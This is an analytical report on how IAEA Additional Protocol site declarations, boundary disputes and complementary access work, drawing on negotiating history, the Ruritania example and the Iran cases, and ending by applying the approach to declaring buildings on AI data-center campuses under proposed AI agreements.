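The Secretariat's explanation also contained a rule of thumb that is missing from the 2004 Guidelines. A site was normally the area inside the external perimeter fence, and its boundary should run along or close to the security barrier, if there was one, with allowance for terrain and man-made boundaries. An analyst could check a boundary drawn this way against a satellite image without knowing what any building was for. But an operator can move a fence, and the rule would leave out a training center across the street. By 2004 the agency had also replaced marshalling yards with cooling towers in its list of supporting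 plant, and had added computing services as an example of what might belong to the site despite being outside the usual perimeter.

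## Disputes over buildings outside the boundary

In its design questionnaires, Ruritania gave the IAEA a boundary for its nuclear research center, AEC-NRC, that included buildings B-1, B-2 and B-3. When Ruritania declared the site in 2001, it drew a tighter boundary that leaves them out. Article 18.b lets a state do this, but the IAEA now has no entries for three buildings at the edge of a site that contains a centrifuge plant.

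### Three buildings sold to private companies

Ruritania explains the change in a one-paragraph attachment, as the IAEA recommends. Scientists in the three buildings once studied how to mine, mill and refine uranium from Ruritania's low-grade ore, which contains less than 50 parts per million. They stopped when it became clear that extracting the uranium would cost more than it would sell for. Private companies then bought the buildings. B-1 now houses research in solid-state physics, and B-2 and B-3 house bioengineering. The new owners are willing to meet the agency and deal with any concerns, but they describe their work as highly proprietary.

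This explanation is reasonable, but the sale is its least important part, because the agency advises that ownership should not decide whether a building belongs to a site. The better reason for leaving these buildings out is that neither kind of research seems to support the center's nuclear work, though Ruritania does not say so directly.

Ruritania also doesn't say whether the companies use anything on the site. Solid-state physicists often study materials with neutrons from a research reactor, and AEC-NRC has one. The bioengineers might get their heating from the center or send it their waste. Article 18.b covers installations that use essential services as well as those that provide them, so an inspector would have good reason to ask about these links.

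The attachment is headed "not part of declaration", so Ruritania could refuse to clarify it. Article 2.c lets the agency demand clarification of information that a state has provided under Article 2, and Ruritania could argue that a voluntary note doesn't count. The agency could probably ask about the site map instead, since the map is compulsory. The owners' offer to meet inspectors is also voluntary, and a later buyer might not repeat it.

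Still, Ruritania is better off including the attachment. The agency has the old boundary on file and would notice the change anyway. Without an explanation, it would see only that the new boundary leaves out three buildings where people once worked on uranium.

Universities and former nuclear centers raise the same problem on a larger scale. A campus might have uranium in one laboratory, a workshop that several departments share, and dozens of buildings with no connection to either.

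Describing the other buildings in an attachment, as the IAEA suggests, is a sensible compromise. The agency learns about an old uranium laboratory without the university having to open every lecture hall. However, the site declaration must be updated every year, while the IAEA does not ask for updates to the attachment, so a description from 2001 could easily list tenants who left years ago.

### What European research centers had to settle

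Real site declarations are harder to discuss than Ruritania's because the IAEA must protect confidential information from states, and a disagreement settled by a letter and a corrected map may leave no public record. Published guidance gives some indirect evidence of what people disagreed about.

The European Union has its own nuclear inspectorate under the treaty that set up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Nuclear sites in the EU send their declarations to the European Commission. The Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) record explanations and understandings from its discussions with "various stakeholders". These presumably answer questions that people had raised, though the guidelines do not name any research center or describe a particular dispute.

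One question was how to treat a research center with several owners, and the Commission's answer is that one site may include different owners, operators and companies. The state appoints a "site representative", who collects descriptions of all the buildings and submits them. A private company on a shared campus may therefore have to describe its building to a representative who works for its neighbor.

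The Commission also advises that a fence does not automatically set the site's boundary. The IAEA Secretariat's rule of thumb in 1996 was that a site normally ends at its perimeter fence, but this works badly at a research center where one fence surrounds both a reactor and a biology institute. If the nuclear buildings are in two separate areas, the Commission suggests explaining in the declaration what the buildings between them do and why they are not part of the site.

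The Commission's guidelines on shared services are narrower than the IAEA's. The Commission wants sites to be large enough for the IAEA to conclude that there is no undeclared nuclear work, but sees no reason to include buildings that do not contribute to the site's "nuclear mission". Hot cells, waste plants and similar installations are part of the site if they are necessary for the nuclear mission. For utilities, engineering support, computer services and training, the Commission recommends deciding case by case, and would include them if they "exclusively serve the nuclear core".

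Suppose a boiler house stands beside a research reactor and heats both the reactor hall and twelve laboratories that do no nuclear work. The IAEA's advice would probably make the boiler house part of the site, because it is nearby and supports the nuclear work. Under the Commission's advice, the state could leave it out, because it also heats the laboratories. The difference hardly matters at a power station, where almost everything serves the reactor, but at a mixed research center it could let the state leave the substation, the workshops and the computer building out of the declaration.

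The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission states that anyone who follows them complies with the Euratom regulation on the points they cover. An operator can therefore use the narrower test without the Commission treating this as a breach, although the IAEA could still ask why the boiler house is missing.

Another problem for research centers was that they often kept small quantities of nuclear material in many buildings. If the operator's design information lists a building as a place where staff measure or once measured nuclear material for the accounts, the Commission automatically treats it as part of the site, even if the material is gone. The Commission suggests that centers concentrate the material in one place and amend the design information, which "may simplify the site definition significantly".

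For example, a center with uranium samples in six of its forty buildings would have all six on the site. If it moved the samples into one laboratory and updated its files, the site might shrink to that laboratory and whatever supports it. This would be convenient for the center, and inspectors would have fewer places to check material. But the IAEA particularly wants to know about buildings that used to hold nuclear material, and it would have to rely on an optional attachment for information about the five emptied ones.

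In 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced the regulation that these guidelines explain. The approved text, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492 of 18 February 2025 approving a Commission regulation* (2025), defines a site as an area "delimited by the Community and a non-nuclear-weapon Member State". Committee 24 had deleted the words that would have required the IAEA's agreement to a boundary, but under the European rule the government must set the boundary with Euratom. The two probably settle some disagreements before the IAEA receives a map.

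The regulation also lets a group of small holders of nuclear material count as one site. The Council and the Commission have promised operators new non-binding guidelines, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2025). The narrow test for shared services comes from the old guidelines, so the new ones may not include it.

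### Asking about a place outside the site

If the IAEA suspects that a state has drawn a site's boundary too tightly, it can use a five-step procedure under Article 2.b.(ii) of the Protocol.

1. The agency picks a location outside the site that it "considers might be functionally related" to what happens on the site.
2. It sends the state a dated and numbered request, indicates how urgent the matter is, and proposes a time for consultations.
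3. The state makes "every reasonable effort" to find out what goes on there and who does it. Its reply describes the type and approximate size of the buildings and the activity, names the occupant, and indicates whether the occupant is private or belongs to the government.
4. The agency compares the reply with its other information. If questions remain, it uses the reply to plan a visit.
5. The boundary stays where it is. If it needs to change, the state can change it in its next update of the site declaration.

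The agency only has to show that the location might serve the site. Article 2.b.(ii) also has no term like "co-located", so the location can be some distance away.

In the IAEA's example, the agency writes to Ruritania on 25 March 2002, and Ruritania apparently receives the request on 8 April. It replies on 28 April, 34 days after the date on the request, with entries for three places:

| Occupant | Where | Buildings | Activity |
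|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO Precision Machining Inc., private | 2.4 km south of AEC-NRC | One floor, about 600 m² | Makes precision, computer-controlled machine tools for various industries |
| Ruritania Railways, state-owned | 2.4 km south of AEC-NRC | Two warehouses, about 800 m² each | Stores heavy-duty casks for rail transport |
| Prestige Metal Fabricators, Inc., private | 7.8 km south of the power station | Two buildings, 1,200 m² in total | Makes corrosion-resistant steel vessels for the chemical industry |

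The agency does not explain why it asked about these places, but the likely reason is that they could support nuclear work. A precision machine shop could help make centrifuge parts, heavy casks could carry irradiated fuel, and corrosion-resistant vessels would be useful for dissolving that fuel in acid, though all three also have ordinary uses.

Ruritania's reply only partly answers the agency's question of whether ARGO's work is related to the research center's. Ruritania reports what ARGO makes but not who buys it, and the form has no column for customers. "Diverse industrial applications" could include use in the centrifuge workshop in building RA-18, 2.4 kilometers up the road. The agency's obvious next step would be to request clarification under Article 2.c, which applies because the reply is itself a declaration. The agency could also ask to visit, though Ruritania has already warned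 that ARGO would need to cover some proprietary equipment first.

Even if ARGO did supply the centrifuge workshop, it would not necessarily belong on the site. A factory 2.4 kilometers away is not obviously co-located with anything at AEC-NRC, and many companies sell parts to nuclear plants from much farther away. A place can be functionally related to a site and still be rightly outside it. This is a good reason not to move the boundary automatically when the agency asks about a place. Otherwise, every useful supplier it asked about would end up on the site.

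The procedure works less well if the building should have been on the site. The agency gets a description, but the state decides whether to redraw the boundary and can delay doing so. If Ruritania accepts in May 2002 that a building belongs on the site, the annual update covering 2002 is not due until 15 May 2003, although Ruritania could send a correction earlier. If Ruritania disagrees, the agency can keep asking questions, request a visit under the rules for places outside a site, or take the matter to its Board.

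### Why the state only has to make a reasonable effort

A state must describe every building on a site, but for places outside the site it only has to make "every reasonable effort". *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reports that this phrase was already in the Secretariat's third draft, before Committee 24 met. The committee made only editorial changes to the article, so governments did not weaken the duty during the negotiations.

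The Secretariat and governments had recognized early that the Protocol would reach beyond the regulated nuclear industry. A government licenses its reactors and can require information from their operators, but it may have no legal power to question a nearby machine-tool company. Although health, safety and environmental rules probably apply to the company, the committee accepted the argument of Germany and others that such rules do not always give a government enough authority.

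Some states wanted more protection. At the first session, in July 1996, Germany proposed that all duties to provide information be subject to national law, and Belgium made a similar suggestion. The Secretariat replied that this would let a state neutralize the Protocol by passing legislation. Argentina and Egypt then asked for a reference to constitutional obligations in the article on places outside a site. The chairman left it out of the next draft, and nobody seems to have pressed for it in this article again.

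The committee argued about what "every reasonable effort" means, mainly in connection with private nuclear research, where the Protocol uses the same words. Mexico found the phrase too imprecise and thought it might create loopholes. Britain wanted it understood as a serious obligation, and the chairman kept it on the grounds that it implied "a very serious effort". Mexico had a point, since neither the phrase nor the chairman's explanation specifies what a government should do when a company refuses to answer.

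Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the negotiating record that a state cannot cite its present or future laws to deny the agency information, and is responsible for passing any laws it needs. On that reading, a government that found it had no power to question ARGO could not simply report this and stop. Article 2.b.(ii) makes no exception for state-owned places, but the standard is also easier to apply to the railway warehouses, because a government could hardly claim that it had tried and failed to find out what its own railway stores.

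The arguments about private property concerned access for inspectors rather than information. In October 1996 Australia and several others argued that a state could not sign a treaty and then use its domestic circumstances to avoid it. Spain, with Japan's support, accepted that international law prevails over domestic law, but objected that parts of the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. It wanted a strict rule for installations under state control and a "best efforts" rule for the rest.

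In January 1997 Germany went further and asked for a reservation about "proprietary rights or searches and seizures" that would have applied even on nuclear sites. Four states supported this and seventeen opposed it. The final text has no such reservation for any location. But if a state cannot give access to certain places that are outside its sites and have no nuclear material, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

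The duty to provide information and access is therefore also firmer inside the site boundary than outside it. Inside the boundary, private ownership does not weaken that duty. If a state sells a building and then redraws the boundary to exclude it, as Ruritania did, only the softer duty applies to the building. The agency's advice to ignore ownership is therefore more important than it looks, and it is unfortunate that the advice is not binding.

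### When nobody has declared the place

In all these cases, both sides know that the building exists and roughly what its occupant claims to do there. Any disagreement is about which rules apply to it. In a dispute about an undeclared place, the agency instead suspects that the state is hiding nuclear work, and the nearest declared site may have nothing to do with it.

Iran is the best-documented example. *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt 2008) collects several cases from the agency's reports. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, was arguing for stronger powers, but the dates are useful whatever one thinks of the proposals.

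In August 2002 the media reported on a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. In September the agency's director general asked to visit them. Iran and the agency scheduled the visit for October, but it did not take place until the end of February 2003.

That same month the agency asked to see a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company, where it suspected uranium enrichment work. Iran at first declined. In March it let inspectors into part of the location but kept one building closed, saying it was used for storage and no keys were available. Inspectors got full access in May but could not take environmental samples until August. By then the premises had been considerably modified.

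The IAEA first mentioned Lashkar Ab'ad to Iran in May 2003, asked in July to visit, gained access in August and took samples in October. The site turned out to have been a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers. Iran had dismantled the equipment in May and moved it to Karaj, together with uranium metal, before inspectors arrived.

Iran did not sign an Additional Protocol until December 2003, so these delays did not test the Protocol's rules. They do show why arguing about site boundaries would have helped little. The agency needed to get inside the Kalaye workshop before anyone changed the building, whether or not the workshop provided essential services to a declared facility. During the negotiations, the United States had warned that the agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could deal only with declared nuclear sites.

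Article 2.b.(ii) would be of limited use in such a case. The agency would first have to connect the suspect place to the activities of a declared site. That might be possible for a centrifuge workshop if the state had declared an enrichment plant, but a weapons laboratory at a military base might have no such connection. The state would then have an unspecified time to reply, and even Ruritania's 34 days would be long enough to empty a small laboratory.

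Goldschmidt proposed a temporary additional agreement for states that had broken their safeguards obligations and were not cooperating fully. Such a state would have 24 hours to provide information about activities at any location the agency considered necessary for its evaluation. The agency would not have to show that the location was functionally related to a site. The UN Security Council could impose the agreement on a state that refused to sign it. Even 24 hours might have been too long in the case of Lashkar Ab'ad, because Iran dismantled the equipment in the same month the agency first mentioned the place.

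Some disputes do not fit neatly into either category. North Korea had not declared the two suspected waste stores at Yongbyon, but they stood near a declared reprocessing plant. If they served the plant, Article 18.b would now make them part of the site wherever North Korea drew the boundary. That rule would have strengthened the agency's legal case, but it would not have gotten inspectors into the buildings.

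## How a site declaration leads to access

The IAEA has to decide whether to believe Ruritania's entry for RA-16, the radioisotope building with hot cells at its nuclear research center. Analysts can check part of the entry from Vienna, but to find out whether technicians also separate plutonium in the cells, the agency would almost certainly have to send inspectors into the building. The Protocol calls such a visit complementary access.

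### What analysts can check from a desk

For each country, a team of IAEA staff called the state evaluation group reviews everything the agency knows and plans the year's visits. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the group works out the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb and estimates how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as near-term, and one of five years or more as long-term. Short routes and routes that involve sensitive work, such as reprocessing, get more checks.

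One of Ruritania's routes would presumably run through RA-16. Workers could irradiate undeclared uranium in the research reactor, move it across the site and dissolve it in the hot cells. Routine inspections at the reactor might catch the irradiation. To detect steps that a state would never declare, the IAEA relies particularly on complementary access, together with analysis at headquarters. RA-16 could therefore be near the top of the list for a visit even if nothing in its entry looks wrong.

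Analysts can still check the entry, because the IAEA compares declarations with one another and with its other information. If the two floors of RA-16 divide its 3,000 square meters evenly, its roof should measure about 1,500 square meters, which an analyst can check on a satellite image in a few minutes. It is harder to judge whether the research reactor could supply enough irradiated material for such a large hot cell complex.

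Satellite images have become a large part of this work. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, about as many as its field checks that year, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also uses radar satellites, which can take images through clouds, and satellites that pass over the same place often.

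North Korea is a good test of what analysts can learn without visiting, because the IAEA has not been able to carry out any checks there since April 2009. Between September 2021 and May 2022, North Korea built an annex to its centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, which added about a third to the plant's floor area. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) also reports signs that enrichment had begun in the annex during 2023. So the agency knew the annex's location, rough size and construction dates, and had a fair idea of its use. An honest site declaration would hardly have contained more. But the agency could not confirm what people were doing inside or how they had laid out the equipment.

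The IAEA had the same difficulty in Iran in February 2026. It told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan linked to its enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026), but it is hard to tell from above what a truck is carrying. The agency had also seen activity at the enrichment sites in Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose without access, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Israel and the United States had attacked Isfahan in June 2025, and Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

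### Where inspectors may go

If analysts find something odd about RA-16, the agency normally has to let Ruritania explain before it asks for a visit. But the agency doesn't need to find anything odd to visit a site. Article 4 allows it to go to any place there "on a selective basis" to assure itself that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The same article bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors could not work through all 26 entries for the research center every spring. They could choose RA-16 this year and the cafeteria next year without having to argue that either is suspicious.

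Outside sites, the conditions for access depend on the type of location. The table summarizes Articles 4 and 5, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints.

| Place | When the agency may visit | Minimum notice | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a site | Selectively, without a prior question | 24 hours; two hours or less if inspectors are already on the site for other work | No alternative |
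| Declared uranium mines, and certain declared stocks of nuclear material and waste | Selectively, without a prior question | 24 hours | No alternative |
| A decommissioned facility | As far as necessary to confirm that it is decommissioned | 24 hours | No alternative |
| Other declared places, such as a centrifuge factory or a private research laboratory | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, without delay |
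| Any other place the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | 24 hours | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means, without delay |

The machine-tool company 2.4 kilometers from the research center belongs in the fourth row, because Ruritania described it in reply to a request under Article 2.b.(ii). The agency could visit only if it had an unresolved question about the company. If Ruritania were unable to let inspectors in, it could offer something else, perhaps the company's delivery records. Under the text, only a state that is "unable" to provide access may do this, but the agency may find it hard to tell whether a government is unable or just reluctant.

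The two-hour notice rule for sites applies only when inspectors are already on the site for an inspection or to check its design information. If the agency wants to see RA-16 and has nobody there, Ruritania gets 24 hours' notice.

Ruritania will also usually know when inspectors are coming. The older safeguards agreements provide for at least a week's notice of most routine inspections. The minimum is 24 hours for non-reactor plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. Only the inspectors' choice of building comes with two hours' notice, so a state may have a week to tidy up the whole site.

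The older agreements allow some routine inspections without warning, and a visit to RA-16 during one of those would be a surprise. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the negotiators never settled how the two kinds of notice fit together in that case, but they think one could assume the two-hour rule applies. Complementary access also takes place only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If the agency gave notice at 4 p.m. and the site closed at 5, inspectors would presumably have to wait until morning.

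### How the negotiators arrived at two hours

Under the Secretariat's first three drafts of the Protocol, a state got no notice if inspectors were already on the site and 24 hours' notice otherwise. In July 1996 the Secretariat told Committee 24 that it would be unreasonable to make an inspector in a control room wait a day to see what was behind a door. But it said a state might reasonably want some warning if the inspector wanted to enter an adjacent building that was not in daily use.

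Many governments worried about that second kind of building. The officials who accompany inspectors around a reactor may not have access to the store next door themselves. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany proposed at least 24 hours' notice for every visit, and Argentina commented that getting into private property might take longer than that.

At the October session, Algeria asked for 36 hours' notice everywhere, while Egypt and Syria asked for at least 48. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that these proposals conflicted with the countries' own safeguards agreements, which already allowed some inspections without notice. The Netherlands would accept a short notice period but did not want inspectors to have to leave the premises while they waited. The Secretariat explained that by "no notice" it had meant short notice, and that its field trials had worked with a maximum of two hours.

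The text the chairman circulated afterwards still contained almost every option in brackets. In January 1997 Germany offered a compromise that kept 24 hours' notice as the general rule but let the agency give two hours "or even less" for places on a site where inspectors were already working. Most of the states that spoke supported this. The United States observed that the idea was not new, since the agency already gave about two hours' notice of its supposedly unannounced inspections.

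Australia wanted two hours to be the minimum notice, and Japan wanted an exception for cases in which even two hours would defeat the purpose. The final text requires at least two hours' notice on a site but allows less "in exceptional circumstances".

Japan understood exceptional circumstances to mean something like "hot pursuit", or the danger that Iraq had posed. The Secretariat found "hot pursuit" too dramatic and wanted exceptional circumstances to also include an inspector seeing something puzzling on a site and asking for an explanation, which is presumably far more common. The Protocol does not define the term, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the record that the agency alone decides when circumstances are exceptional.

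Syria and Saudi Arabia were still asking for 48 or even 72 hours. The chairman refused to reopen the question because the older agreements already contained a 24-hour rule.

### What the field trials showed

Field trials of the new measures gave the Secretariat one piece of evidence that short notice was practical. Inspectors already at a site asked at very short notice for access to other places there, and in 34 of 35 cases they were inside within 15 minutes.

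This answers the worry about keys and escorts fairly well, since most doors on a cooperative site evidently open quickly. But the sample is small. Even if the 35 cases were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of slow cases as high as 15 percent.

The trials cannot show how an unwilling state would behave, because the governments involved had agreed to help test the system and presumably had nothing to hide in those buildings. Nobody could have predicted the missing keys at Iran's Kalaye workshop from trials with friendly governments, however many succeeded.

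The result is more useful as a benchmark. If a cooperative site can open almost any door in 15 minutes, a site that needs three days will have to give a good reason. The delay itself is then evidence, though it doesn't show what was in the room.

### Inside the building

If the agency decides to visit RA-16, it has to give Ruritania written notice of its reasons and of what the inspectors will do there. During the negotiations, Britain worried that a state might use this requirement to stall, for instance by disputing the reasons until the notice period had passed. On a site, the agency can probably avoid much of this stalling because it can cite the general purpose in Article 4 without revealing any particular suspicion.

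Ruritania may send officials along, provided that they don't delay the inspectors. It also has three months to reject a newly approved inspector, and it can ask for the withdrawal of one it has already accepted. The right to enter within two hours is less useful if a state keeps out the inspectors who know what to look for. In 2023 Iran asked for the withdrawal of several experienced inspectors, which according to the IAEA "directly and seriously affected" the agency's work, especially at enrichment plants.

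Once inside, the inspectors may look around, use radiation detectors, apply seals and take environmental samples. They would probably wipe surfaces in and around the hot cells, since a few particles of plutonium could contradict the declared use. The results would come later, from the agency's laboratories in Austria or others in its international network. When Algeria asked for three samples each time, so that the inspected state could analyze one and keep another as a control, the Secretariat replied that this was already its procedure.

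Inspectors may examine safeguards-relevant production and shipping records at a declared factory outside the site, but Article 6 does not list examining records among the things they may do at a place on the site. In RA-16 they could test the cells for plutonium, but the Protocol therefore gives them no clear right to read the log of what technicians had processed there. The older safeguards agreement may give them that right if the building holds nuclear material. Otherwise the agency would have to ask Ruritania for clarification, or hope that the operator volunteered the log.

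The agency can introduce new methods if it has shown they are technically feasible, its Board has agreed to them, and it has consulted the state. Algeria, Egypt and several others had wanted each state to be able to refuse a new method. The Secretariat preferred Board approval because it would make the rules more uniform. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the committee understood approval to mean that the Board had reviewed the method without objection, so no formal vote is needed.

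### Managed access

The operator of RA-16 may have good reasons for not showing inspectors everything. Under Article 7 a state can ask for managed access for three kinds of reason:

- to keep information that would help others make nuclear weapons from spreading;
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements;
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

Germany pressed for the first of these to keep centrifuge technology secret. It argued that the agreement under which it, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States kept that technology classified was among the most effective nonproliferation measures ever taken. Germany and Australia also wanted to cover physical protection, and Germany gave the example of site maps that must not leave the premises. An inspector does not usually need to know how the guards would respond to an attack.

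The committee rejected some broader grounds for managed access. Germany had proposed "classified" information and Australia "national security" interests, but the Netherlands objected that a state could label anything classified. The United States, which had used managed access in arms control inspections with the former Soviet Union, also warned against a system in which everything would be subject to managed access.

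Whatever the state's reasons, the arrangements must still let the agency do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activity, and to resolve a question about the declaration. In RA-16, the operator might cover a screen that shows a proprietary process but let inspectors take swipes from the cell beside it. It could not keep them away from the hot cells altogether if the question was whether somebody had separated plutonium in them.

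The state decides what counts as commercially sensitive, and the agency decides which activities are necessary. Greece wanted the text to make the second point explicit, but the chairman thought everyone already understood it. This division seems reasonable, but the two sides still have to find an arrangement that satisfies both, possibly while inspectors wait for access.

South Africa objected on more practical grounds. It told the Board in December 1995, and again in March 1996, that states could not realistically specify in advance which places would need managed access, and that keeping such information up to date for every building would be almost impossible. Belgium, Germany and South Korea later tried to delete the provision on advance warning. The United States and several others defended it because states could still make a request later. The Secretariat added that participants in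 the field trials had found the provision easy to use and that it had helped them avoid surprises.

In the final text, a state "may" tell the agency about such places when it submits its declaration. South Africa was right that a compulsory list would go out of date, particularly if it were updated only once a year. But with a voluntary list, a state can leave a building off and ask for managed access only when inspectors want to go in. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record on how early a state must make the request or how to agree on arrangements within two hours.

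The IAEA advises a state that sees a continuing need to control access to part of a site to propose arrangements as soon as possible. For places outside a site, the state can wait until it receives notice of a visit, which usually leaves at least a day to work out arrangements.

A state that requests managed access must still declare everything it otherwise would. Ruritania must describe a building in the usual way even if it plans to cover half of the equipment when inspectors come.

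### What the state hears afterwards

The agency has 60 days after the visit to tell Ruritania what its inspectors did in RA-16. If it had raised a question about the building, it must also report the results within 30 days of establishing them. The protocol sets no deadline for establishing them, so a slow laboratory analysis can delay the answer.

If the visit was selective and not prompted by a question, Article 10 does not require a separate report of the results. Ruritania would learn that inspectors had looked around and taken samples, and would then wait for the agency's annual conclusions. During the negotiations, Argentina asked for the analysis behind those conclusions, but the final text doesn't require the agency to provide it. The Secretariat explained that under the older agreements it did not report detailed results unless there was a discrepancy or another problem.

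### How often inspectors go, and what they have found

Complementary access is a small part of the agency's work. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 183 such visits for that year, up from 140 in 2017. They made up about 6 percent of the agency's 3,011 field checks in 2018. The total number of checks has hardly changed since then, with the IAEA reporting more than 3,000 for 2024 and Xinhua nearly 3,000 for 2025, but neither figure separates complementary access from other visits.

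By the end of 2018 more than 130 states had a protocol in force, so the average was fewer than two visits per state, including visits to sites, mines, factories and everything else. Ruritania's two sites have 39 entries. If inspectors made two visits a year and took the entries in turn, they would reach each one about once every twenty years. The agency doesn't take entries in turn, and a building full of hot cells will get more attention than a security gate. A government that wants to hide something also cannot be sure which building inspectors will visit next. But most entries in most site declarations probably go many years without a visit.

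The number of visits is unlikely to rise much. The IAEA has been revising its plans for individual states, and it reports that the expected number of field checks has stayed the same or fallen for almost all of those states.

The best-known published findings come from Iran, which applied the Protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021. In 2019 the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors then used complementary access at three undeclared locations: Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and "Marivan" in 2020. Samples from all three contained uranium particles.

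The IAEA spent years asking where the particles had come from. Its director general told the Board that Iran had repeatedly either not answered or not given technically credible answers, and had tried to sanitize the locations. In 2023, after Iran supplied more information, the IAEA stopped treating the particles at one of the locations as an open issue, but it did not change its assessment of what had happened there. It later concluded that all three locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

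These visits are good evidence for environmental sampling but weaker evidence about site declarations, because Iran had not declared any of the three places and inspectors did not find them by following up an entry for a building. Much less public evidence exists about ordinary buildings on declared sites. The agency's annual statement gives conclusions for whole states, so if inspectors had visited a building like RA-16 and found only radioisotopes, the public would probably never have heard about it.

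## What a declaration of an AI campus would say about each building

Published proposals for AI agreements cover chips in detail but hardly cover buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the more detailed proposals. Seven include a register of accelerator locations, and only one would require states to gather their accelerators in monitored facilities. None of the policies it compares is a description of the buildings on a campus.

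*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence. The treaty would require any set of accelerators with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the state has declared.

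Each state would send the treaty's technical body a register of these clusters within 120 days. The register would give the location, type and number of the accelerators, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any accelerators.

The draft defines twenty terms, but "facility" is not one of them. Its definition of AI hardware includes power supplies and cooling equipment, yet the register covers only accelerators and their connections. A state could presumably comply by listing 400,000 accelerators at one street address, without saying how many buildings are there or what each one is for. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged site diagrams, but their own register does not include one.

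This is a gap, though perhaps a small one, because the draft also provides for inspectors and cameras inside declared facilities at all times. Inspectors who work in a data hall every day can see how many floors it has without a form. The form would be more useful for nearby buildings without declared accelerators or inspectors.

Other proposals come a little closer to describing buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report led by researchers at RAND, suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of comparing a plant with its declared design, to prevent anyone from building a data center with hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, would have states jointly monitor the gates through which accelerators enter and leave. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that paper lists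 tracking chip locations as the first of three goals.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special verification hardware in data centers and add a data center that both sides have checked. That scheme concerns what happens on the chips, so a building-by-building declaration has to start from the form used for nuclear sites and from what real campuses contain.

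### Data halls

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight very large server buildings. The research group Epoch AI tracks it using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 megawatts (MW), or 824 MW in all. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other losses. Epoch AI estimates that each building holds the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s, roughly 8,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

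One building can contain several data halls. A Texas filing for the second building at Abilene lists four data hall spaces and an office. An entry that said only "data hall" would be true but would leave out the internal walls, and a hidden room is easier to create in a building that already has several rooms. The entry should give the number of rooms with servers and refer to a separate design document, as Ruritania's entry for its enrichment plant did.

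Floor area is much less informative for a building on an AI campus than for a laboratory. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the main halls are usually the largest buildings seen from above, with flat, pale roofs. An equally large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Two buildings of 40,000 square meters might therefore differ in IT power by 100 MW, which is why IT power is the first figure to ask for about a data hall.

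The entry should also mention servers not used for AI. Many data centers have both kinds, though under MIRI's draft, states would avoid mixing them where they can. Scher and Thiergart note that mixing AI chips with other chips, or old chips with new ones, makes it hard to judge a building's activity from its power.

### Substations, generators and batteries

A substation lowers the voltage of grid power so that the campus can use it, and a switchyard routes power without changing its voltage. Together they limit how much power the campus can draw from the grid. In the United States they are usually outdoors and easy to recognize. In China they are often inside a rectangular building, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so a declaration would save analysts some guesswork.

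The most useful thing to know about a substation on an AI campus is its capacity, which an entry with only a floor area, like the one for Ruritania's nuclear substation, would leave out. At Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built, FAS identified three substations. The local utility said in 2025 that one supplied 8 MW and another 142 MW, and that it expected to deliver 150 MW more through the third. Together, the three would supply 300 MW from the grid.

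Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the IT power there at 340 MW, excluding cooling, so either the operator runs the servers below capacity or some of the power comes from elsewhere, most likely gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site in April 2025, when xAI had permits for 15 temporary ones. FAS could see 12 in an image from that October. An entry reading only "power generation" would have been accurate on both dates, but it would not have shown the change that people in Memphis were complaining about. A useful entry would give the number of turbines and the output of each.

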